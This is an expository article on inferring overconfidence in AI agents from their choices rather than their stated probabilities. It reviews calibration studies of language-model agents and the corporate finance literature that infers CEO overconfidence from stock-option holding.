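# Inferring Overconfidence in AI Agents from Their Choices Instead of Their Stated Probabilities

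## Overconfidence, stated probabilities and revealed beliefs

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps, using tools and seeing the results. It is overconfident when it overestimates its chance of being right or of succeeding. Researchers usually look for overconfidence by asking the agent for a probability, called its stated probability, and comparing it with how often the agent succeeds. Economists also infer people's beliefs from what they do, such as which bets they take or when they commit, by working out what belief would explain those choices. Researchers have begun to apply this method to AI agents.

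*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of the asking method. Three models attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions average 107 lines across four files. A second agent running on the same model then read each finished patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. This agent could read files and search the code but not run the tests. The estimates averaged 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 22% of the tasks, 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which solved 35%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 27%.

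The researchers also asked for estimates before and during the work. Before it began, when the estimating agent saw only the task description and the existing code, the average estimate was 70% for GPT, 64% for Claude and 99% for Gemini. During the work, they showed the agent the partial attempt at the quarter, half and three-quarter marks, and the estimates fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Claude's final figure is below its actual success rate, so whether Claude Opus 4.5 counts as overconfident here depends on when it is asked. Confidence fell about as much on attempts that went on to succeed as on attempts that failed, so the drop was of little use for predicting which attempts would fail.

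Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate helped. The average estimates dropped to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude, at roughly twice the cost per task. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of success, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

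In this design, the number came from a copy of the same model that was looking on, rather than from the agent that did the work. The number also had no consequences, because no agent had to decide whether to submit the patch, ask an engineer to look at it or give up. The design therefore leaves open whether an agent's choices would have shown the same error. An agent that believed its 77% should have submitted most of its patches. If it had asked for help on most of them instead, that would suggest the 77% did not reflect what it believed.

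All three models date from late 2025, but the pattern has since appeared in other models. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions by searching the web, and asked them for a probability at every step. Halfway through, the agents' confidence averaged 77%, but they succeeded 31% of the time. By the last step, their average confidence had fallen to 65%.

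### Three senses of overconfidence

A choice that reveals one kind of overconfidence may not reveal another. Moore and Healy distinguished three kinds in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 paper that reviewed the psychology literature. *Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student guesses that she had the best score in the class but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure of an estimate. When people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a true figure, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain it less than half the time. The agents in the Kaddour study overestimated, and "overconfidence" without a qualifier will mean overestimation here.

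Detecting overestimation requires a choice whose payoff depends on the agent's own success, such as whether to bet on its answer or take a sure sum, or whether to submit a patch or hand the task back. To detect overplacement, the payoff must depend on rank. In *True Overconfidence, Revealed through Actions*, Cheung and Johnstone (2017) let 120 people divide their earnings between a safe account and a risky one that paid better if they finished in the top half of a group of four. An AI agent faces a similar choice when it can do a task itself or pass it to another model.

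People's answers can suggest overplacement where there is none. Cheung and Johnstone retell an example from the economists Benoît and Dubra in which half of all drivers are good and never crash, a fifth of the bad drivers crash, and drivers know only their own record. The 10% who have crashed know they are bad drivers. Each of the others can correctly work out a 5/9 chance of being good. If asked for a yes or no, 90% of drivers therefore call themselves good without anyone having made a mistake. Yes-or-no choices have the same weakness. Whether someone enters a contest that pays the top half shows which side of a threshold their belief is on, but not how far from it.

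Choices reveal overprecision more subtly. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, participants estimated an unknown quantity when guessing too high and guessing too low were penalized differently. Anyone unsure of the answer should shift their estimate well away from the more heavily penalized error. Participants shifted theirs less than their actual knowledge warranted. An agent setting a time limit for a job it has never run is in much the same position.

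Difficulty complicates all of this because people tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones. Moore and Healy show that even someone who reasons correctly would do so. In their model, a person leaving a quiz has a prior expectation *m* and a noisy impression *y* of how it went, and their best guess at the score is the weighted average *αm* + (1 − *α*)*y*. If they expected 5 out of 10, came out with the impression that they scored 2, and give each equal weight, they will guess 3.5. If the true score is 2, they have overestimated themselves without making any error in reasoning.

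Language models show the same hard–easy pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Overall, they averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but the gap varied widely by task. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they averaged 34% confidence, although the true probability of being right was under 10%. On science trivia, nearly all of them were underconfident.

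None of the three agents in the Kaddour study solved more than 35% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. Some of their overconfidence is to be expected, because any noisy judge of tasks this hard would overestimate its chances, but it is difficult to say how much without the same agents' estimates on easy tasks. Noise seems unlikely to explain all of Gemini's overconfidence, since its estimates before starting averaged 99%. Noisy estimates drift toward the judge's prior expectation, so they would average that high only if Gemini already expected to succeed almost every time.

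### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal can be good or bad in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely its probabilities match actual frequencies. If the signal is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out true. Discrimination is how well the signal separates successes from failures, whatever its average level.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks and succeeds only on the first. It had stated a 90% chance of success for each of the first two tasks and 70% for each of the other two. Its average stated probability was 80% and its success rate was 25%, a gap of 55 percentage points. Kaddour and colleagues report this signed gap, one of several common measures, as overconfidence.

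*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups cases by stated probability and averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate across the groups, weighted by group size. The agent succeeded half the time when it stated 90%, a difference of 40 points, and never when it stated 70%, a difference of 70 points. The average is 55 points, for an ECE of 0.55.

The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better. Here the score is (0.01 + 0.81 + 0.49 + 0.49) / 4 = 0.45.

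*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Numbers assigned at random would give 0.5 on average. Here the one success ties with one failure and has a higher number than the other two, so the AUROC is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83.

The table sets this agent beside two others that face the same four outcomes.

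| Stated probabilities | Average gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 70%, 70% | +55 points | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 35%, 35%, 15%, 15% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| 25% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Subtracting 55 points from every stated probability corrects the average but doesn't change the AUROC. The agent that always answers 25% is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone decide which patch to check. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

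These distinctions change the interpretation of the bug-hunting result. For GPT, the prompt lowered estimates by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that did not. This brings the average estimate closer to the actual success rate without making bad patches any easier to identify, and Kaddour and colleagues got a far better ECE (0.01 against 0.30) just by rescaling the ordinary reviewer's estimates. Estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8). This suggests that the prompt helped them detect bad patches, but with 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the difference could be due to chance.

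Ordinary review after the work was poor at telling successes from failures in all three models, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.58. The research agents in the study by Li and colleagues averaged 0.85 at the end of a run, though they were still badly overconfident. Halfway through, no signal the researchers tested exceeded 0.60. They attribute the difference to agents switching lines of search, so that confidence at the midpoint often concerns a path the agent later abandons. Three of the models also did command-line coding tasks and reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end, so coding itself does not explain the poor results in ordinary review. The two studies may differ because Li's agents judged runs they had just carried out, while Kaddour's reviewers saw only a patch.

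Overconfidence is also not universal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%. However, these were single questions, without tools or a long run of steps.

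Training can also change the probabilities an agent states. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, for stating probabilities at each step that matched the episode's outcome. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

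### Where the numbers come from

Asking a model how confident it is is the easiest way to get a confidence number and works with any model, but the answer is sensitive to how the question is asked. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layperson, with about the same accuracy. Those models are old now, and newer ones may be steadier. Still, a number that changes with the assigned persona is hard to treat as a direct measure of what a model believes.

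A second source is the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. Researchers need access to those probabilities, which in practice often limits them to open-weight models. Stated confidence can differ widely from token-probability confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher on the same questions, for a set of models that includes the small Gemma-3-4B.

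Whether token probabilities or stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones seems to depend on the task. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models answering without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B. Token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a ten-step scale. In the long research runs of Li and colleagues, however, confidence stated at the last step outperformed every token-based measure for every model and benchmark. A plausible reason is that confidence stated at the end can reflect the whole run, while token probabilities measure how predictable the next words are, and an agent can write very predictable sentences about a false lead.

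The remaining option is to run the task several times and see how often the answers agree. In the Li study, agreement measures based on eight runs per question came fairly close to matching the performance of stated confidence. On one benchmark of expert-level questions, a measure that groups answers by meaning did better than stated confidence for both models tested. But eight runs take eight times as much compute, and an agent that makes the same mistake eight times will look certain. Agreement is also hard to define for code, where two correct patches may share almost no lines.

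### From choices to beliefs

Expected utility is the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The same calculation can be used to infer beliefs. If we know how much an agent values each outcome and see what it chooses, we can work out which probabilities would have made that choice reasonable. These probabilities are the agent's revealed belief. They often form a range rather than a single number, because one choice shows only that the belief lies above or below some threshold.

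Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2016), in *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, used a list of choices to narrow the range. People answered a quiz question and then chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a bet that paid £10 if their answer was right. Someone who thinks the answer has a 67% chance of being right should value the bet at £6.70, choosing it over smaller sums and rejecting it for larger ones. Risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff, can distort this measure. A risk-averse person with the same 67% belief might value the bet at only £6, and an observer who ignored risk aversion would infer a belief of 60%.

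This distortion can turn a finding of overconfidence into one of underconfidence. When Murad and colleagues asked people how confident they were, they found the usual pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. A different group, who made the bets, appeared underconfident on both. Correcting for each person's attitude to risk removed much but not all of that underconfidence.

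Researchers can also try to design experiments in which risk aversion doesn't affect the choice. In *Betting on own knowledge*, Blavatskyy (2008) offered people a prize if a randomly drawn answer of theirs was right, or the same prize from a lottery whose odds matched their share of correct answers, without telling them about the match. Under expected utility theory, risk aversion doesn't affect this choice because both options are gambles for the same prize. Most people took the lottery, which Blavatskyy read as underconfidence, but they may also have disliked betting on unstated odds.

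Two experiments compared people's stated beliefs with the beliefs revealed by their choices. In *How Do Beliefs about Skill Affect Risky Decisions?*, Bruhin, Santos-Pinto and Staubli (2018) had people value gambles with known odds, which showed their attitude to risk, and then gambles whose odds were set by their own rank on a reasoning test. The beliefs estimated from these choices correlated only 0.46 with the beliefs people stated. The estimated beliefs predicted risk-taking better than the stated ones, but they had an advantage because the researchers had estimated them from the same gambles. Cheung and Johnstone found closer agreement. The two kinds of belief had the same average in their experiment and correlated strongly, though the revealed ones were nearer to 0 or 1.

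Kumaran's experiment gives a first hint of how language models' stated confidence relates to their choices. After each model had answered and stated its confidence, a separate prompt let it either give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by up to 0.26 of AUROC. If the same holds for agents, the reviewers in the Kaddour study would probably have approved many bad patches as well. But the user was fictitious and a wrong answer carried no penalty, so the result does not show what the models would do when a mistake has serious consequences.

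That gap is harder to fill for agents than for people. Murad and colleagues could offer participants £10 and be fairly sure that they all wanted it. A researcher who writes stakes into a prompt has to assume that the agent gives them weight. An agent that submits every patch may believe that each one is probably right. It may also give little weight to the harm from a bad patch, which lowers its action threshold, the lowest probability of success at which acting is worth more than the alternative. Or training may have left it with a habit of submitting regardless of the patch. Corporate finance researchers faced a version of this problem two decades ago when they studied executives who held their own companies' stock options for longer than seemed wise.

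## How corporate finance infers overconfidence from executives' choices

Large American companies pay their chief executives (CEOs) partly in stock options. An option gives the executive the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, which is usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the strike price is $20 and the shares later trade at $30, the executive can make a $10 profit by exercising the option, which means buying the share at $20, and immediately selling the share. Most executive options last ten years and vest fully after four, meaning the executive can then exercise all of them. From then on, the executive can take the profit or keep the option and hope for a larger profit.

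Malmendier and Tate's *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005) used CEOs' choices to hold their stock options to infer what they believed about their own companies. Their *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007) examined whether the CEOs who held their options also bought more companies. Both studies used the same records of large US firms from 1980 to 1994, which list each CEO's options year by year, with their strike prices and the time left before they expire.

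### Why holding a valuable option suggests optimism

An ordinary investor is usually right to wait before exercising an option. The economist Robert Merton showed in 1973 that, dividends aside, exercising early gives up the right to decide later, which never has negative value. An investor who worries about the risk can sell the option or bet against the shares instead.

Executives cannot sell their options, and they cannot legally hedge them by short-selling company stock. Their pay, reputation and next job also depend on the company, so a bad year can hurt all of these as well as the value of their options. Once the share price is high enough, the risk of holding the options for another year outweighs the benefit.

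A simplified example shows how much optimism a decision to hold options can imply. An executive has $1 million in safe assets and 200,000 vested options with a strike price of $20. The shares trade at $30, so exercising now would bring in $2 million, for a certain total of $3 million. Suppose that in a year the shares will be worth either $45 or $15. Holding would then leave the executive with either $6 million or $1 million. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should hold if the chance of the higher price is above 40%.

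Economists often describe risk aversion with the utility function *u*(*w*) = *w*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where *w* is wealth and a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk. With γ = 3, the executive should hold only if *p*/36 + (1 − *p*) is less than 1/9, where *p* is the chance of the higher price. That requires *p* to be above 91%. If the market has priced the shares fairly, *p* is 50%. An executive this risk-averse who holds must therefore be far more optimistic than the market, while a risk-neutral one need not be optimistic at all. So the belief a researcher infers from the choice to hold depends heavily on how risk-averse the researcher assumes the executive is.

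Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy developed a fuller model of the exercise decision in 2002, and Malmendier and Tate took their cutoffs from it. In this model, an option is worth much less to an executive than to an investor who can trade freely (Misra and Shi, 2007, *Option exercise by CEOs*). The difference grows with the executive's risk aversion and the share of their wealth that depends on the company.

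Malmendier and Tate assumed that a CEO has a risk-aversion coefficient (γ) of 3 and holds about two-thirds of their wealth in company stock. Such a CEO should exercise an option with five years left once it is 67% in the money, meaning that the share price is 67% above the strike price. At the start of the final year, the benchmark is only 40%, because the CEO has less time left to gain from waiting. If the CEO instead holds half of their wealth in company stock, the five-year benchmark rises to 100%. Malmendier and Tate could not observe any CEO's total wealth or attitude to risk, so they applied the same benchmarks to everyone.

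### The option and stock-purchase indicators

The best-known indicator is Longholder. In the merger study, it classifies a CEO as overconfident if, at least once during their tenure, they held an option into its expiration year even though it was at least 40% in the money at the start of that year.

Suppose a CEO holds an option with a strike price of $20, and the shares trade at $30 as the option enters its final year. The option is (30 − 20)/20, or 50%, in the money, which is above the 40% threshold, so the CEO is a Longholder. At a share price of $27, the option would be only 35% in the money, and holding it would not make the CEO a Longholder. One option that meets the test is enough to classify the CEO as overconfident for every year in the data, including the years before the option's final year.

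The cutoff makes little difference. The 2005 version of Longholder had no cutoff and counted any option that a CEO held into its last year. More than 85% of those options were in the money, and the median was 253% in the money, which means a share price of about $71 for an option with a $20 strike price. In the merger study, Malmendier and Tate got similar results with every cutoff from zero to 100%.

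Holder 67 applies the Hall–Murphy benchmark earlier in an option's life. In the merger study, it classifies a CEO as overconfident from the first time they fail to exercise an option that has five years left and is at least 67% in the money, and the CEO keeps that label in all later years. For the $20 option, that means a share price of at least $33.40. The 2005 version required at least two such failures. Both versions exclude CEOs who never held such an option, because otherwise a CEO whose shares had performed badly would be classified as not overconfident simply for having no qualifying option to exercise.

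The third indicator, Net Buyer, uses purchases of company stock by CEOs who kept the job for at least ten of the fifteen years studied. They count as overconfident if their first five years included more years of net buying than of net selling. Malmendier and Tate then examined their companies' investment only in later years, so that a single piece of good news could not explain both the purchases and the investment.

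All three indicators are designed to detect CEOs who overestimate their company's future under their own leadership. Overprecision should lead a CEO to exercise options sooner rather than later, because a CEO who underestimates how much the share price might move will see less value in waiting. General optimism about the economy gives a CEO no reason to hold their own company's stock in particular.

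The indicators often classify different executives as overconfident. In the investment study, the correlation was 0.25 between Longholder and Holder 67, 0.06 between Holder 67 and Net Buyer, and 0.01 between Longholder and Net Buyer. Malmendier and Tate took these figures to suggest that the indicators capture the same effect. That seems too strong a conclusion for Net Buyer, which is almost unrelated to Longholder. The revised versions of Longholder and Holder 67 in the merger study have a higher correlation, 0.47, but both are based on the same options.

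### Press portrayals and earnings guidance

Malmendier and Tate also built a measure from press coverage, which did not depend on options. They searched five publications, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist*, and counted the articles that described a CEO as "confident" or "optimistic". They then counted the articles that used words such as "cautious", "conservative" or "steady", or described the CEO as not confident or not optimistic. They classified a CEO as confident in a given year if the first count was higher than the second over all previous years.

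The measure is noisy. Wayne Huizenga, who ran the video-rental chain Blockbuster, was a Longholder and had two "optimistic" articles and one "conservative" one. In one of the "optimistic" ones, an analyst was commenting on a forecast of how many households would own video recorders. Across the sample, 55% of the articles in the confident group relied on the CEO's own expressions of confidence, so the measure partly records what CEOs said. It also has no benchmark for how confident a CEO should have been. Its correlation with Longholder was 0.1.

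Other researchers have used earnings guidance, the forecasts of profit per share that companies give investors. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) includes two such measures. The first, High Forecast, classifies guidance as optimistic if it exceeds the profit the company later reports or, when the guidance is a range, if its lower end does. The second, Point Estimate, identifies companies that give a single number instead of a range, which may be a sign of overprecision.

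High Forecast has the advantage of checking a prediction against an outcome, as calibration studies do with stated probabilities. But guidance is a public statement, and a CEO may have reasons to sound optimistic or set a target that is easy to beat. One missed forecast may also be bad luck, so the measure is more useful over many quarters.

### What overconfident CEOs did with their companies' money

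Malmendier and Tate's investment study starts from a model in which a CEO chooses how much to invest and overestimates the return by a fraction Δ. Suppose that investing *I* million dollars really returns 20√*I* million. The best choice is $100 million, where one more dollar invested returns one dollar. A CEO who overestimates returns by 20% wants to invest $144 million.

If the company has enough cash and safe borrowing capacity, this overconfident CEO will invest the full $144 million. Otherwise the company must sell new shares, and the CEO will think their market price is too low, so the CEO will invest less than $144 million and will increase investment whenever extra cash comes in. A CEO with accurate beliefs will invest $100 million regardless of the cash available. The model predicts that investment will follow cash flow more closely under overconfident CEOs, especially at companies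 that depend on selling shares.

The table shows how much more companies invested for each additional dollar of cash flow when the indicator classified their CEO as overconfident. The *t*-statistics allow for several years of data from one company not being independent. A value of about 2 or more is conventionally significant.

| Indicator | Eligible CEOs | Classified as overconfident | Extra investment per extra dollar | *t*-statistic |
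|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 67 | 113 | 58 | $0.23 | 2.59 |
| Longholder | 661 | 85 | $0.18 | 1.33 |
| Net Buyer | 158 | 97 | $0.42 | 1.57 |

All three estimates point in the predicted direction, but only the one for Holder 67 is clearly significant. The estimate for Longholder, the indicator that later researchers adopted most widely, is not, although it was significant when Malmendier and Tate corrected for dependence between years in a different way. The better evidence for Longholder comes from dividing companies into fifths by how much they depended on selling shares. The extra investment was $0.50 per dollar in the most dependent fifth (*t* = 3.52) and was not significant in any of the other four. Overconfidence predicts this pattern, unlike many of the alternative explanations.

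The share of CEOs classified as overconfident also ranges from 13% under Longholder to 61% under Net Buyer, partly because different groups are eligible for each indicator. Still, these figures cannot all be estimates of how common overconfidence is among CEOs, and each depends on where the researchers set the threshold.

The merger study covered 394 of the firms. Longholders completed at least one acquisition in 16% of company-years (108 of 662), compared with 11% for other CEOs (343 of 3,249), so their odds of making an acquisition in a given year were 65% higher. The difference remained when Malmendier and Tate compared CEOs of the same company. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never held an option to its last year and made no acquisitions in the four years studied. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some options that long and made four acquisitions in eleven years.

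CEOs might make many acquisitions because they have many good opportunities, so Malmendier and Tate also looked at how investors responded. They compared the buyer's share price with the S&P 500 index over the three days around each announcement. On average, the buyer's shares trailed the index by 0.90 percentage points for Longholders' bids and 0.12 points for other CEOs' bids, a difference of 0.78 points. The difference grew to 1.12 points after they adjusted for factors such as the method of payment and the CEO's holdings.

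Investors reacted worst, at −160 basis points, to bids that Longholders made after they had first held an option to its final year. Malmendier and Tate suggest that investors may have learned from the CEO's behavior, but there were only 63 such bids. The results for Holder 67 also changed with the number of days included and with whether failed bids counted, so the announcement evidence depends mostly on Longholder.

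The press measure gave similar results for mergers. CEOs whom the press had described as confident had 1.8 times the odds of other CEOs of making their first acquisition in a given year, or 2.5 times after adjusting for age, education and job titles. Malmendier and Tate counted only articles from before that year, so coverage of the deal could not have produced the result.

### Rival explanations

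A CEO might hold options for reasons other than overconfidence. To account for the main results, such a reason must also explain why the same CEOs made more acquisitions and why investors disliked those acquisitions. A desire to run a larger company at the shareholders' expense would explain bad acquisitions, but not holding the options. A CEO with that motive would know the acquisitions were bad and, with their own money at stake, should exercise the options and sell the shares early.

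Inside information is a more serious alternative explanation, since CEOs may sensibly hold their options because they know good news is coming. Malmendier and Tate tested this by comparing what the options earned with what the CEO would have made by exercising earlier and putting the proceeds in the S&P 500. On average, Longholders would have done slightly better by exercising one, two, three, four or five years earlier, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

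The returns for Holder 67 are less clear. In the investment study, Malmendier and Tate found that, across 182 sets of options held by 86 CEOs, holding earned an average of 3.6 percentage points a year more than exercising and buying the index, assuming CEOs sold at the year's highest price. They treated this as no better than the market because the standard deviation was 20 points. But if each set of options were independent evidence, the standard error would be only 1.5 points and the gain would be significant. The conclusion therefore depends on how far one CEO's sets of options count as separate cases. The merger study's revised version of Holder 67 gives a clearer result, with an average difference of half a point.

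Malmendier and Tate also separated Longholders who usually gained by holding from those who usually lost. The losers' odds of making an acquisition were 3.4 times those of CEOs who were not Longholders, while the winners' odds were 1.4 times as high. This is hard to explain if Longholders both held and made acquisitions because they had good information. However, the difference between winners and losers was not significant (*p* = 0.14), and some losers may have had good information but bad luck.

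Another test is whether CEOs hold options repeatedly, since a CEO is unlikely to have good news year after year. Among CEOs with an option above the 67% benchmark, 32% of those who had never held one before held it, compared with 64% of those who had done so once before. This suggests a stable cause, but that cause could be a taste for risk or a company's rules rather than a belief.

Misra and Shi examined market timing directly, using CEOs of S&P 500 companies from 1994 to 2003. They scored each CEO's decisions to exercise or postpone exercising options over the previous three years. A CEO earned a point for postponing before a year of higher returns or for exercising before a year of equal or lower returns. A CEO lost a point for postponing before a year in which returns did not improve. They classified CEOs with a total of zero or less as overconfident. In the following year, 42% of the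 overconfident CEOs exercised options, compared with 52% of all CEOs in the sample.

CEOs were also more likely to exercise when current returns were high relative to the next year's (57%) than when they were low (47%), so some seem to have anticipated returns, or at least acted as though they had. Misra and Shi acknowledge the main weakness of their classification, which is that a reasonable decision to wait can look overconfident after an unlucky year. A useful indicator has to rely on what the CEO could have known at the time, or average over enough decisions for luck to cancel out.

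Signaling is the idea that CEOs hold options to persuade investors that their companies have good prospects. If this worked, investors should have reacted well to Longholders' bids, but they reacted badly. Longholders also continued to make more acquisitions after the options had expired and could no longer send a signal, though that estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Still, investors might have reacted even worse without the signal.

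Directors may also pressure CEOs to hold, for appearances or under a formal rule. Malmendier and Tate addressed this by comparing CEOs of the same company, reasoning that boards changed little over the period. This removes any influence that was constant at a company, but not a condition that a board imposed on one CEO and not on the next. Malmendier and Tate say they have no direct evidence against the possibility that boards misjudged the signal's value.

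Taxes can explain why a CEO holds options, because waiting to exercise them postpones the tax on the profit. But postponing a personal tax bill is no reason to buy another company or to invest more when cash comes in. Procrastination can also explain the holding but not the acquisitions or the investment. More than two-thirds of Longholders had made other transactions in their portfolios in the two years before their options' final year, so most were not ignoring their finances altogether, though some may still have neglected their options.

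Taxes and procrastination probably did not produce the merger results, but either could lead a researcher to misclassify individual CEOs. If a third of Longholders held their options for tax reasons, the other two-thirds could still make the group more acquisitive than other CEOs. A researcher comparing groups could accept these errors because they would mostly weaken the result, but a board deciding whether its own CEO is overconfident could not accept them.

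Risk tolerance is the hardest alternative to exclude. In the example above, a risk-neutral CEO would hold if the chance of a higher price were above 40%, so a CEO with the fair estimate of 50% would hold without being overconfident. Such a CEO would earn no more than the market on average, so the tests against inside information do not rule out this explanation. Malmendier and Tate argue that a risk-neutral CEO would choose the best investments for shareholders, so investors should welcome the CEO's bids. Risk tolerance could explain investors' negative reaction only if the CEO sought risk for its own sake or some other problem led risk-tolerant CEOs into bad deals.

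They add that a CEO who enjoys risk should have no preference for paying in cash or for buying companies in other industries, since such purchases spread risk. Longholders seemed to prefer both, but the evidence is weak. Their odds of paying entirely in cash were 1.2 times those of other CEOs. That difference was not significant, although the preference was clearer at companies with low market valuations. Their odds of buying a company in another industry were 2.5 times those of other CEOs, and their odds of buying one in the same industry were 1.7 times, but the difference between those two figures was not significant either.

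The investment study found that overconfident CEOs were more likely to borrow than to sell shares when they needed money. This fits the theory that they thought their shares were underpriced, but a CEO who is comfortable with risk might also prefer debt. Net Buyer is harder to reconcile with risk tolerance, because buying more company stock would require a CEO to be risk-seeking on average. Together, these results make overconfidence a more plausible explanation for the group than risk tolerance. They would be more convincing if someone had measured these CEOs' attitudes to risk separately, as Bruhin and colleagues did with laboratory subjects.

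### Comparing Longholder with personality assessments

All of this evidence concerns what CEOs did. Kaplan and colleagues looked for independent evidence of what Longholders are like. The consulting firm ghSMART had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior management jobs, mostly between 2001 and 2012. Each interview lasted about four hours and covered the candidate's life from childhood. The interviewers then graded the candidate on 30 characteristics, such as analytical skill and openness to criticism. The researchers used 28 of these and identified 67 candidates who ran a public company, nine of whom were Longholders.

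The Longholders had lower grades on ten characteristics. Interviewers rated them as less organized, less analytical, less likely to keep commitments, worse at listening and less open to criticism. They also had weaker professional networks. Psychologists have linked most of these traits to overconfidence, and Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the Longholder measure reflects it.

Two results went against that interpretation. Earlier research suggested that overconfident people would be calmer under pressure and quicker to act, but Longholders scored lower on both. More simply, Longholders tended to score lower in general. Kaplan and colleagues examined this with factor analysis, which summarizes many related scores in a few underlying ones. The first factor rose with every characteristic, and they interpreted it as general ability. Longholders scored significantly lower on this factor but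 not on the other three.

Lower ability could lead CEOs to hold options with or without overconfidence. Less able people may overestimate themselves more, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, which Moore and Healy's model predicts without any special bias. But in a 2021 revision of the study, Kaplan and colleagues note that a less able CEO may fail to work out when to exercise the options. The same CEO might treat the year's cash flow as a budget to spend, which would also produce the investment result.

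Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate overconfidence from low ability by repeating Malmendier and Tate's investment analysis on their own sample. Investment followed cash flow more closely under Longholders, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. Investment also followed cash flow more closely under CEOs with lower general ability. The Longholder effect remained when they included Longholder and the ability scores together. In the version published in 2022, they conclude that Longholder is correlated with lower ability but still captures distinct aspects of overconfidence.

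This conclusion is tentative because there were only nine Longholders. One or two unusual CEOs could change the averages, and the significance tests for individual characteristics are not corrected for the number tested, which was 28. The interviewers did not rate overconfidence itself, so the assessments show only that Longholders have traits that often accompany overconfidence, and many of these traits also accompany lower ability. An effect that remains after adjusting for measured ability could reflect overconfidence or some part of ability that the interviews did not measure.

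The same study found, somewhat reassuringly, that Longholders' companies were similar to the rest in size, profitability and debt. The other CEOs had also held options that were well in the money, so they had a chance to become Longholders. High Forecast, the measure based on optimistic guidance, was also linked to lower ability, while Point Estimate showed no consistent pattern. Holder 67's results were similar to Longholder's but weaker.

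### Disputes over persistence and data

If holding options reflects a lasting trait, a CEO should keep doing it after moving to another company. Bayat, Salehnejad and Kawalek's *Does CEO's Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?* tested this with data from 1996 to 2014. Of the 35 CEOs with at least three years of data at each of two companies, Holder 67 classified 57% as overconfident at one company but not the other. Among 635 senior executives, 41% changed classification.

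If each classification were a coin toss, half of the CEOs would be expected to change classification. The 57% who did are therefore no evidence of a stable trait, although 35 CEOs are too few to rule one out. Executives tended to hold options at companies with strong growth prospects, high cash flow and little debt, and to exercise them at weaker ones. Bayat and colleagues conclude that the company's circumstances drive the decision, and they reject repeated holding as a measure of overconfidence.

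This is a better test of persistence than Malmendier and Tate's, because following a CEO within one company cannot separate the CEO's influence from the company's. It also raises a problem for the investment results, because if CEOs hold options when cash flow is high and prospects are good, those conditions may also affect how the company invests. Malmendier and Tate adjusted for cash flow and market valuation, but these may not capture everything a CEO knows about the company's prospects.

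However, Bayat and colleagues tested only an approximation of Holder 67. Their main source, the executive-pay database ExecuComp, has detailed records of individual option grants only from 2006. For earlier years, researchers know the total value of a CEO's unexercised options but not the strike price and remaining life of each one. Bayat and colleagues therefore estimated an average strike price across all of them, as several earlier studies had done. An average cannot show whether an option has five years left. The average also moves with the share price, so a CEO who joins a company with a weaker share price might change classification without behaving differently.

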